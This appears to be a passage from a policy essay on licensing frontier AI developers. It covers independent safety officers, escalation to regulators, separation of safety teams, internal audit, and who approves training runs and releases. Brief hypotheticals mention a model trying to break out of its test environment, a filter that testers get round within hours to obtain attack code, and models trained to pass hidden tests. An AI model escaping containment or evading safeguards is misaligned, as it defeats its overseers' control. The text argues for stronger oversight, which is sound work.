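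The vacancy alone does not explain the collapse. While it still had a risk officer, the bank bought many of the long-dated bonds that later lost value, and the review also criticised its board, managers and supervisors. Nobody can know whether a risk officer would have stopped the change to the model, but objecting to such changes is a risk officer's job, and nobody at the bank held that job for most of 2022. Regulation YY requires a bank to appoint a risk officer but sets no deadline for replacing one.

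EU medicines law deals with this better. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a company applying for a licence to manufacture medicines to have the services of at least one Qualified Person, a specialist who certifies each batch before it goes on sale. *Directive 2001/82/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a parallel law on veterinary medicines that the EU has since replaced, required the licence holder to have one "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. A factory whose only Qualified Person resigns cannot lawfully release another batch until it finds a replacement, so companies have a strong reason to keep a second one available.

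An AI licence could require the company to name a qualified deputy safety officer in advance, tell the regulator within a day if the officer leaves, and appoint a permanent successor within, say, 90 days. The deputy would have all the officer's powers in the meantime. If both posts were vacant, the company could not release a new model. Having a deputy would also make it harder for an officer to extract concessions by threatening to resign just before a launch.

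A developer could also hire a safety officer from outside. Both the GDPR and the medicines directives allow a company to fill the equivalent post under a service contract. For frontier AI, though, the likely candidates work at the few firms that test models for the developers, and these firms may not want to upset a client.

### Advising, monitoring and blocking

The bank officer mainly advises, the data protection officer mainly monitors, and the Qualified Person can block a release.

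| | Bank chief risk officer | Data protection officer | Qualified Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Oversees risk limits and controls, and reports failings | Advises on data protection law and monitors compliance | Certifies that each batch meets the law and its specification |
| Who hears from the officer | Risk committee and chief executive | Highest management level | Government inspectors can read the register she signs |
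| Main protection | Pay must fit objective judgement | No instructions, and no dismissal or penalty for doing the job | Her own standing with the national authority |
| Can she stop the activity? | No | No | Yes, by refusing to certify |

Regulation YY leaves commercial decisions with managers. For example, senior managers must approve any new product that could significantly affect the bank's liquidity before the bank offers it, and the rule gives the chief risk officer no vote. The officer is responsible for resolving failings in risk management as well as reporting them. The White House Accord combines these roles in the same awkward way, since its internal teams repair the controls they are supposed to check.

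The Qualified Person's power comes with a personal obligation. According to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, she must register with the medicines authority in the country that licensed the factory, or obtain its approval. She then certifies each batch in a register, which the company must keep available to inspectors for at least five years. *Batch Records*, a commentary on the EU's manufacturing guide, explains that all the records must be available to her but that production staff can evaluate and sign many of them. One person could hardly certify the output of a large factory if she had to read every document herself.

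The law does not require the Qualified Person to be independent of the business. The veterinary directive allowed a licence holder with the right qualifications to act as his own Qualified Person. The law relies instead on the Qualified Person signing in her own name, knowing she could lose her professional standing if the certificate is false.

A Qualified Person's power over a batch of medicine would not transfer easily to AI. The Qualified Person checks the batch against a specification that a regulator has already approved, and can test whether a tablet contains the right dose. No comparable specification exists for a safe frontier model, so an officer with a general veto would have to judge whether each model was safe enough, a question on which experts disagree.

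A narrower certificate could avoid most of this problem. Before each release, the officer would certify that:

- the company had run every test its safety framework requires, on the version it is about to release;
- the results were below the framework's danger thresholds, or the company had added the safeguards that the framework requires above them;
- the safeguards in the tested version were switched on in the product.

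The company could not release the model without a certificate signed by its independent safety officer. The certificate would mostly cover questions of fact, so the officer could sign it and still argue that the release was unwise. A rule like this would probably have caught xAI's release of Grok 4 without the evaluation results that its framework had promised, if the certificate had also covered publication of those results.

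The licence would have to define a "version", because a model can change after it is certified. New weights, a weaker filter, or a new tool that lets the model act on other companies' computers should probably all require a new certificate, while a change to the colour of the chat window should not. Some cases would be harder, such as a small round of extra training meant to make the model more polite, which could also weaken its refusals.

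### An escalation from objection to regulator

An officer who can only advise, or who wants to object on grounds her certificate does not cover, needs the right to escalate, which means taking an objection past her superiors to the board or the regulator. Regulation YY requires a bank's chief risk officer to report failings and emerging risks to the risk committee, but it sets no deadline for a reply. That can work in a bank, where many risks build up over months, but an AI company can release a model in an afternoon, before anyone has answered the officer's objection.

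Suppose an officer's team tests a model that is due for release in a week. They find that a few hours' effort is enough to get round the filter that stops it from writing working attack code, but the product manager thinks the tests are unrealistic. A licence could set out the following steps:

| Step | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|
| The officer objects in writing to the manager in charge of the release | As soon as she has evidence | The model version, the evidence, and what would satisfy her |
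| The manager fixes the problem or rejects the objection | Two working days | His reasons, with his signature |
| The chief executive decides between them | Two working days | His reasons and her reply |
| The board safety committee hears the officer without the chief executive present | Three working days | Minutes and each member's vote |
| The company sends the file to the regulator if it still intends to release | At least two working days before release | Everything above, unedited |

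Under this draft, a dispute would last at most nine working days before the company could go ahead. Having fixed deadlines matters more than their exact length. If a manager misses a deadline, the objection should move up automatically, because otherwise he could defeat it by ignoring it. The draft also assumes that the release waits during the dispute, which depends on who has authority over the release.

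If a model seems to be trying to break out of its test environment during a training run, the safety officer should be able to telephone the committee's chair and the regulator that evening and write a report later. She should also be able to bypass anyone she believes is hiding the problem. The licence should not require her to go through the chief executive in every case, because she most needs the right to escalate when the chief executive is the one hiding the problem.

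The officer should keep the log of objections herself, in a form that people can add to but not alter. It seems reasonable to keep entries for five years, as with the medicines register. The regulator could then see how often managers overruled her and whether she turned out to be right. A company with no objections in two years would deserve a closer look, because either its models are unusually safe or its officer has stopped raising concerns.

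The regulator needs duties too. If it receives a file and does nothing, the company may later claim that the government had no concerns. The licence could state that silence is not approval, and the law could require the regulator to reply to the officer within a fixed time. Smith's worry about the lack of machine learning expertise in government applies less strongly here than to testing models, because it is easier to judge an argument between two experts, with their evidence attached, than to discover the problem.

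Company lawyers will dislike a log of the officer's warnings, because a written warning that the chief executive overruled would be very damaging in a lawsuit if the model later hurt someone. Managers may therefore encourage the officer to raise concerns in conversation instead of in writing. The law could keep the log out of civil lawsuits, but then people harmed by the model would lose some of the best evidence of what the company knew. I doubt any drafting completely removes this tension, but keeping the log confidential during the escalation and open to courts after a serious accident seems a tolerable compromise.

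### What whistleblower laws add

Whistleblower laws can protect a safety officer who takes her objection outside the company. California's SB-53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes safety officers. An officer may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the matter. She must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

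SB-53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who made the report every month, and its officers and directors every quarter. The channel is useful to a junior researcher who has seen something alarming. It does much less for the safety officer, because everyone in the dispute already knows who objected.

The main difficulty is that these laws are designed for wrongdoing, but most escalations will be about disagreements. An officer who thinks the safety margin is too thin may not be able to show a specific danger or a breach of the law. Even if she can, the attorney general has no duty to answer before the model is released. If the company punishes her, she can sue, but the model will have been out for months by the time a court decides.

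The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months, and the AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of that Act. Three months is reasonable for a suspected fraud but far too slow for a dispute about next week's release. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would create federal protection against retaliation, but that protection, too, would come after the event.

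A licence needs its own escalation procedure, and whistleblower law should protect officers whom the company punishes for using it. The licence should also make clear that a confidentiality agreement cannot stop an officer from talking to the regulator.

### What the evidence from banks shows

Two well-known studies of American banks seem to disagree about whether risk officers help. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) found that banks with strong risk functions took less extreme risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that banks with chief risk officers held more of the riskiest derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency).

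Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. They built a yearly index for each bank from six measures. Four covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether she was an executive officer, whether she was among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered whether an independent director on the risk committee had financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average.

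The measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample, from 1995 to 2010. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower the next year, depending on the statistical method. For a bank with average tail risk, that would be a modest reduction, from 4.7% to between about 4.4% and 4.1%.

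Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. But careful banks may both take fewer risks and hire stronger officers. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time and running further statistical tests. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not fully explain the result, but conceded that cause and effect are very hard to separate here.

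The same study found that banks with the worst losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This is particularly relevant to mandates because it suggests that the companies that most needed a strong officer did not choose to have one.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied the 157 largest American banks over the same years. According to a summary by the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to hold over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives, but no more likely to hold futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

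The researchers suggest two reasons. Risk managers had lost influence during the calm 1990s and rebranded themselves as people who could increase profits, so by the time banks promoted them, many saw their job as getting the best return for a given risk. The second reason is what the researchers call "organizational licensing", in which trading managers felt less need to police themselves once their bank had an officer in charge of risk.

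Both findings can be true. Pernell and her colleagues looked at whether a bank had an officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured mostly how much rank and support the officer had. By their broad definition every bank in the sample had an officer by 2008, so having one cannot explain why some banks did better than others that year. The studies also measured different outcomes. A bank could hold more swaps and still see its share price fall less, for example because it lent more carefully.

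Some of the link with derivatives may also be reverse causation. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading businesses had stronger risk functions, perhaps because banks that plan to trade more hire someone to oversee the traders.

The officer's view of her job also matters. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of risk officers in banks, found that some wanted an expert voice in important decisions, while others wanted to build risk into the way the bank measured performance. High rank probably makes either kind better at what she is already trying to do. This may help explain why many Canadian banks, as Pernell points out, appointed risk officers before 2008 without getting into nearly as much trouble with derivatives, though she presents that as a puzzle, not a finding.

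Neither study tests what happens when the law forces a bank to appoint an officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) tried to test this in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, using the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. Rules under the Act required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer by 2015. Of the 23 banks in the sample that met this threshold, 19 already had one when the Act passed and four did not. The researchers compared how the daily volatility of the two groups' shares changed.

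Volatility fell in both groups, but it fell less in the four banks that the law had forced to appoint an officer. The gap was about 23% of the typical bank's volatility. This would suggest that the mandate made these banks riskier than they would otherwise have been, but four banks is a very small sample, and the 19 others had seen larger jumps in risk during the financial crisis, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards. Without the 2008 and 2009 data, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, finds no evidence of a causal effect in either direction.

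This is weak evidence that mandates fail and no evidence that they work. The researchers counted anyone with "risk" in their title as an officer and could not see whether that person actually reported to the risk committee, so they could not tell strong officers from token ones. They suggest that some banks may have appointed officers without giving them any power.

The bank studies suggest that an AI licence should specify the safety officer's rank, pay and access, not just her title. They also suggest giving her a narrow job. An officer who weighs the commercial benefits of a release against its dangers may end up advocating releases, so her charter could confine her to severe harm and leave the benefits to the many staff who already consider them. To limit organisational licensing, the licence could require the release manager to sign his own risk assessment before the officer sees it.

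### Safety officers in AI companies and bills

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the best-known example at an AI company. Under the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, the officer approved training and deployment decisions, received staff reports of possible breaches, including anonymous ones, and had to tell the board about breaches that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm. These powers helped Anthropic get the highest score for an executive risk officer in a comparison by Stelling and colleagues.

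The post was much weaker on independence. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder. Kaplan had the rank that Ellul and Yerramilli found valuable, and he would have been hard to remove. But he also owned a large stake in the company and helped to lead the research that the policy might require him to stop, which looks like a plain conflict of interest under the reasoning in *X-FAB Dresden*. Even the strongest officer in the industry would therefore probably have failed a licence condition that required a reporting line outside the business.

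Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (2025) would also legally require large developers to identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for carrying out their safety frameworks. Developers would have to describe how employees can raise concerns and how the company protects them from retaliation. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but companies would have 30 days to correct them.

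The proposal does not require the officer to be independent of the product business, and it gives her no right to go to the board or the regulator. A company could appoint its chief executive to the role. Because the officer is responsible for putting the framework into practice, she is more like the executive who answers for safety at an airline than someone who challenges that executive. This is understandable in a proposal about transparency, but a licence that copied the phrase would make someone accountable without necessarily giving anyone the job of raising objections.

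In the United Kingdom, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in March 2025. It would oblige the government to make regulations requiring any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have an "AI responsible officer". The officer would have to ensure that the business used AI safely, ethically and without bias or discrimination, and that its data was unbiased as far as reasonably practicable.

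The bill covers far more businesses than a frontier licence would, including, for example, a letting agent that uses a chatbot. In a business that small, the owner would presumably be the officer, so a protected reporting line would make no sense. The bill also omits almost everything that would make the officer effective at a frontier developer, including who may dismiss her and whom she can turn to when the chief executive disagrees. Ministers could add these terms in the regulations, but a separate, stricter rule for the few companies that train the most capable models would be simpler.

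## Separating safety work from product teams, and auditing it

A safety officer with secure pay and a direct line to the regulator can still know very little, because she relies on tests that other people run. If those people work for the manager who wants to release the model, he can decide which tests they run, how long they have and whether they get promoted. Separating the testers from the product business removes his control over these decisions, but "a separate safety team" can mean several things, so a licence has to specify which it requires.

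### How separate a team can be

A company can give a safety team its own reporting line, its own budget and computing power, its own bonus criteria, and the authority to delay work, and it can grant any of these without the others.

With a separate reporting line, someone outside the product business hires the tester, reviews her work and decides whether to promote her. This costs almost nothing, since it changes only the organisation chart. But nearly everyone in a company eventually reports to the chief executive, so the testing and product lines meet there if not sooner. If the head of testing reports to the executive who runs model training, the lines meet directly above the head of testing.

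A separate budget would include computing power reserved for the safety officer's tests. A fixed reserve would shrink relative to training as models grow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable AI systems doubles about every six months. At that rate, a fixed reserve would be only a quarter as large, relative to training, after a year. A licence could avoid this by setting the reserve as a percentage of the computation the company uses for training.

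A tester whose bonus depends on the launch date has the same incentive against delay as a director paid in shares. Paying her for each problem she finds would be no better, because she would soon report trivial ones. A simpler rule would list what her bonus must not depend on, such as launch dates, revenue and user numbers, and let the safety officer judge the quality of her work. Shares are harder to rule out, because a company can afford to pay one officer entirely in cash but might be unable to hire a hundred testers that way. A licence might therefore have to let ordinary testers own shares.

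The strongest form of separation lets the safety team stop a step from going ahead until someone has dealt with a specific problem. This power is narrower than a general veto, since the team cannot block a release merely because it considers the release unwise.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear regulators have required a version of this separation since 1970. Criterion I in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* covers quality assurance, roughly all the planned work that gives confidence that a plant's safety-related parts will perform properly. Quality staff must have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, propose or provide solutions, and verify that the solutions were carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them this freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The people responsible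 for quality at each site must also have direct access to the managers they need.

Under Criterion I, quality managers may consider the budget, but they must not report to someone who would put the budget first. Suppose an AI developer plans three weeks of tests to see whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, but its executives allow only one week after a rival's launch. Under a similar rule, the lead tester would need a boss who could insist on the other two weeks without missing their own targets.

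Criterion I allows various organisational structures, because plants differ in their size, activities and locations, provided that quality staff have the required authority. That flexibility would suit AI developers too, but it makes an inspector's job harder. Checking that an organisation chart includes a safety team is quick, but an inspector may have to interview a dozen people to decide whether the team's independence is "sufficient".

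Other parts of the appendix are easier to check. Someone other than the original designer must verify a design, though both may work for the same organisation. Someone other than the person who did a job must inspect it. A plant's documents must identify any mandatory hold points, which are steps that cannot proceed without a designated representative's consent. Auditors must not have direct responsibility for the areas they audit.

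A document from EFCOG, an association of American energy contractors, sets out stronger duties for quality staff, who must also be able to ensure that further processing, delivery, installation or use is "controlled" until someone has properly dealt with a defect. An AI licence could similarly require that, if a release test fails or has not been run, the model stays at its current stage until the safety team has recorded a resolution.

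The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes carrying out the quality assurance programme a condition of every reactor operating licence. Under the *Standard Review Plan* (1981), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed an applicant's quality organisation before formally accepting an application for a construction permit, and looked for evidence that the programme was already running. An AI authority could likewise refuse to consider an application until the testing team had worked on at least one of the developer's existing models.

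The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker for the checks themselves, because an AI tester often has to invent the test, whereas a nuclear inspector can compare a weld with a drawing. The people who know most about how the model might fail are also usually the people who built it.

### Which work belongs in which line

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sorts an AI company's teams into the three lines. The executive who runs product development or research has final responsibility in the first line, and Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between executives because that tends to dilute it. The second line is mainly the risk management team and the legal and compliance team.

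Some teams could fall on either side. Lawyers who only write opinions are in the second line, for example, but lawyers who are actually responsible for making sure a product complies are in the first. It therefore helps to sort tasks instead of departments, roughly as follows:

| Task | Line | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training models and building products | First | This is the activity that creates the risk |
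| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and building filters | First | It changes the model or the product |
| Testing versions of the model during training | First | Builders need the results within hours |
| Proposing danger thresholds and choosing the required tests | Second | Builders would be setting their own exam |
| Final tests before release, with questions the builders have not seen | Second | It checks the builders' claims |
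| Checking whether the tests took place and measured anything useful | Third | It checks the testers as well |

AI differs most from banking in the second row. Making a loan and checking it are separate activities, so a bank can give the checking to a separate team and carry on lending. But a lot of AI safety work is part of building the model. Alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, often produces new training methods. Safeguards research produces filters that become part of the product.

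A licence that moved everyone with "safety" in their job title out of the first line would therefore deprive the people training the model of colleagues who know how to make it safer. If those colleagues kept working on the model from the second line, they would be checking their own work.

Schuett goes further, suggesting that companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. This seems right for people who build safeguards, but not for people who test them. A conventional risk management team has probably never tried to find out whether a model can write working attack code. If the company keeps everyone who can do this in the first line, the second line will struggle to assess the most important risks.

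The nuclear rule on design suggests that nobody should certify a safeguard they helped build, which is a better dividing line. An engineer who moves from the filter team to the testing team could test the biology evaluations on her first day but would have to wait before testing the filter. Gomez and colleagues mention similar cooling-off periods for auditors who come from technical teams. A general ban of a year or two would be too strict for a field with so few experts, so the restriction should cover only the person's own work.

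Separating information can be as useful as separating people. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often run its evaluations during training, and may consciously or unconsciously play down worrying results. Before release, a separate team may run further tests with prompts hidden from the developers, who then cannot train the model, even accidentally, to pass those tests. A licence could require such tests at little cost, although the testers would need to replace the prompts regularly because prompts tend to leak.

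Some adversarial work can also stay close to research. Schuett describes Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which runs experiments to show how the company's alignment methods could fail. Those researchers need to understand the methods in detail, so putting them in a distant compliance department would make them worse at their job.

### What internal auditors would do

Internal audit, the third line, is a specific team that usually reports through the board's audit committee, not any check done by employees. The safety officer tells the directors how dangerous she thinks a model is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that assessment. For example, the officer might report that a model gives novices little help with biological weapons, and the auditor might add that the testers used an older version.

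Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are accurate and whether filters work against people trying to bypass them. System-level audits cover the safeguards around the model, such as access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection against theft of the weights. Governance-level audits cover decisions, including whether objections reach the board and whether a release had the required approvals.

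Companies will probably prefer governance-level audits because they are the cheapest and least disruptive, and stay accurate longest. Auditors can do most of the work with documents and interviews. But these audits can miss a technical failure entirely. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but had not patched known vulnerabilities. If a licence required only "an annual internal audit", a developer could comply by auditing its committees every year without ever auditing its filters.

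An audit starts with a list of risks that the auditors score by likelihood and severity. They take a risk, such as a criminal using the model for a major cyberattack, and trace the steps that would lead to harm. For each step, they note the control that should prevent it, such as the test that detects the capability, the filter that blocks the request, the monitoring that notices misuse, or the team that responds. They can audit each of these controls, and the board approves a plan that covers the most important ones.

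The sample plan by Gomez and colleagues begins with an audit of the cyber capability tests and sets aside 100 days for it. The auditors would ask whether the tests would reveal a dangerous model if staff ran them properly, and whether staff did run them properly. To answer the first question, they would study the test methods and decide whether these resemble real attacks. To answer the second, they would look at completed tests and model performance data, and interview the evaluators.

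The auditors then write up each problem with a risk rating, its likely effect, a recommendation, management's response, a deadline and the name of the person responsible. In one illustrative finding about incident logs, the company had deleted important parts of users' conversations under its normal retention policy before investigators could examine them. The auditors recommended a separate retention period for flagged sessions, such as 90 days, and would ask for evidence of the change before closing the finding.

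Audits are slow compared with AI development. Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would coincide with about one release in three. They suggest keeping annual audits for structures that change slowly, auditing the riskiest areas more often after an incident, and automating checks on things like access logs. Auditors can also complete a rapid review of a new problem in six to eight weeks.

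Even a rapid review takes too long to be routine before each release. Auditors are better placed to check afterwards whether the safety team did its job, and a licence should not allow audits to replace that team.

The auditors can be employees, outsiders or a mixture. Employees can work within the company's security system, but people outside the company may doubt their independence. An outside firm may have a conflict of interest if it wants to sell the company consulting services, and it would need access to some of the company's most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. A licence could let a new developer start with an outside firm and build its own team later, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024.

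Professional standards expect internal auditors to have unrestricted access to whatever they need, which is a problem when that includes model weights a foreign government might want to steal. But auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a control looks sensible, not whether it works. In audits connected with the Boeing 737 MAX, auditors had to examine what staff were doing to discover that they systematically failed to follow written procedures.

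Companies can reduce the security risk without refusing auditors access, for example by letting them examine records in a secure room or for a limited time. Where even this is impossible, Gomez and colleagues say the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance. A licence should require the company to pass that statement to the regulator. Otherwise, the company could present a clean audit report even if the auditors had seen little more than an organisation chart.

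Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must already assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the assessment. A licence that required internal audit would limit that choice, but it would also make it harder to give the task to the managers whose work is being assessed.

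Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. A worried engineer could tell them about a dangerous model without taking secret information outside the company, and the auditors could raise her concern with the board without asking her manager. He acknowledges that this is not a typical task for internal auditors. It could also make their ordinary work harder, because managers may be less open with auditors they suspect of collecting complaints.

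Schuett acknowledges several limits of internal audit. It can slow down releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessments, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He thinks the delay would have benefited society, but a company under commercial pressure may disagree. Senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. And very few people know both auditing and frontier AI, so developers would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

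The evidence that internal audit reduces danger is limited. One survey that Schuett cites, in which 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany took part, compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. That is encouraging, but managers who have just been through an audit have an obvious reason to believe it helped.

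### What separation can cost

A separate safety team may have less information and less influence. Schuett reports the criticism that the second line sees only what the first line chooses to show it, and may not realise this. An engineer who notices a model behaving strangely will probably mention it to a colleague at the next desk, while a tester in another building might get only a summary a month later, or hear nothing about it.

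Builders also make many important choices early, such as what data to train on and which tools the model may use. If the safety team first sees the model at the final tests, it can object only when changes are hardest to make. Other staff may then come to see the team as a source of delay and stop asking for its advice.

Critics also point to the record of the three lines model in banks. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) identified four weaknesses, which Schuett summarises. Banks often rewarded the first line for making profits at the expense of reducing risk. The second line was often too close to the people seeking profits and could pick up their attitudes. It also often lacked the skills to challenge them. Internal audit depended on the knowledge and experience of individual auditors, which might be inadequate.

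Not all of these complaints count against separation. If the second line was too close to the traders, the natural remedy is to move it further away, but if it lacked skills, the remedy might be to bring it closer so that its staff learned how the business worked. A licence that only increased the distance could fix the first weakness while making the second worse. Neither change would address the complaint about incentives, because moving the second line does not change what the first line is paid for. A licence could address that complaint directly by making release managers repay part of their bonus if they skipped a required test.

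According to Schuett, the first explicit mentions of the three lines model probably date from 2003, and it became popular only after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators began to recommend it. It is therefore also a little misleading to say that the model failed before the crisis. In 2008 a weak risk function often failed, which is not quite the same as the model failing. Later scandals are better evidence against the model, though Schuett points out that companies may have implemented it badly. He found no high-quality studies of whether it helps organisations achieve their risk objectives.

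Another common criticism is that extra layers create a false sense of security, much like the "organizational licensing" that Pernell and her colleagues suspected in banks with risk officers. With three lines, testers may also pass a doubtful result because auditors will look at it later. Auditors therefore have good reason to examine the whole arrangement from time to time. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) treats the effectiveness of the three lines as a likely subject for audits.

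Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding a fourth line, made up of supervisors and external auditors who work closely with internal auditors. Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog (2016) also argued that this could make up for some of the shortcomings of the other three. Opponents replied that more lines would overcomplicate the model. That objection is weaker for a licensed AI developer, because the licensing authority would exist anyway. The licence could require the head of internal audit to meet the authority twice a year without executives present, and let her call it at other times.

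### Embedding testers in product teams

A company can avoid some of the drawbacks of separation by placing testers in product teams while the safety function employs them. The tester sits with the engineers, attends their meetings and reads their experiment logs from the start of the project, but the safety officer sets her pay, reviews her work and decides on her promotion. This seems compatible with Criterion I, which leaves the structure open but requires that quality staff have direct access to management wherever they work.

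A safety researcher working within the product team would hear about strange behaviour the morning after it happened, and could suggest a different training method while the change was still easy to make. This would probably work better than a completely separate team for most of development.

This arrangement still has serious weaknesses. The tester will spend far more time with the engineers than with the safety officer, and she may want the engineers' approval whatever her reporting line. This is how the bank risk staff whom Arndorfer and Minto described could come to share the traders' attitudes. If her next job is likely to be in the product team, she has another reason to avoid annoying that team. A licence could hardly forbid such moves without making the post unattractive, but the company could record them and let auditors look for testers who raised few objections shortly before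 changing jobs.

The engineers can also keep things from her by holding the important conversations elsewhere. Automatic access to test results and training logs would help, since nobody would have to remember or agree to send them to her, but it would not cover private chats.

The most awkward problem is that a good embedded tester ends up helping to build the model. If the engineers adopt her suggestions for a filter, she is no longer the right person to certify it. The company therefore needs someone else to run the final tests, preferably a colleague who has not worked on the model but can ask her what worried her during development. That means paying two scarce experts instead of one. Moving embedded testers to a different project after each major release would also limit how close they get to one team, but the company would lose some of the knowledge that made embedding them useful.

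## Who may decide to start a training run or release a model

Tests by people who have not worked on a model are wasted if the company releases it before the results arrive, or if nobody who reads the results can stop the release. A licence can guard against this by naming the person who makes each important decision and listing what that person must review before deciding.

Developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in 2024 have already promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they have set. They also promised to assign roles and responsibilities for keeping these commitments, but the text leaves the choice of roles to them (reproduced in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

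The frameworks that companies have published since then differ on what they require a company to stop. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By its count, nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. Naver, Amazon and xAI have conditions for halting deployment but not for stopping a training run, and Cohere has neither.

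### Five decisions

A licence could cover five decisions: starting a large training run, continuing once a model crosses a capability threshold, letting staff use the model, releasing it to the public, and restarting after a pause. For each, the written allocation must specify who proposes the step, whom they must consult, who decides, who can stop it, what happens if they disagree, and what the company records. The draft below uses the safety officer's certificate and the board safety committee's power to delay.

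| | Start a large run | Continue past a threshold | Allow internal use | Release to the public | Restart after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Head of training | Head of training | Head of the team that wants the model | Release manager | Head of the paused work |
| Whom they must consult | Safety officer, head of security | Safety officer, outside testers | Safety officer, head of security | Safety officer, outside testers | Safety officer, whoever investigated the cause |
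| Who decides | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive or a named deputy | Chief executive | Chief executive |
| Who can stop it | Committee, until the full board votes | Committee, until the full board votes | Safety officer, until the chief executive replies in writing | Safety officer, by withholding her certificate; committee, until the full board votes | Safety officer, until she has evidence of a fix |
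| During a disagreement | The run does not start | The run waits at its last saved state | Staff do not get access | The model stays internal | The pause continues |
| What the company records | Planned computation, expected abilities, safeguards due | Test results, reasons for going on | Users, tools, monitoring | Certificate, objections, replies | Cause, fix, evidence that the fix works |

The decision to start a training run rests on a forecast, because the model does not exist yet. The head of training should therefore have to record how capable she expects the model to become and which safeguards will be ready by then. If the model turns out much more capable than forecast, everyone involved will have a reason to stop and reassess.

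Continuing a training run past a threshold raises two questions: whether the model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough. Different people should answer them, because a manager who expects trouble over the safeguards has an incentive to find that the model falls just short of the threshold. What happens if no one decides matters more here than elsewhere, because the run continues while people argue. Developers routinely save the state of a training run, so a pause leaves chips idle but loses little work.

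Internal use is easy to overlook, but a model with broad access inside a company could do a lot of damage before its public release. OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of OpenAI's safety practices by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants legislation to require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it begins internal use and when it releases the model (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)).

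The licence has to define public release. Otherwise, a company could give a model to a few hundred trusted customers, call this a test, and widen access each week until almost everyone has it. A simple rule would count giving the model to the first outside customer as a release, and require a new decision whenever the company removes a limit that the previous decision relied on.

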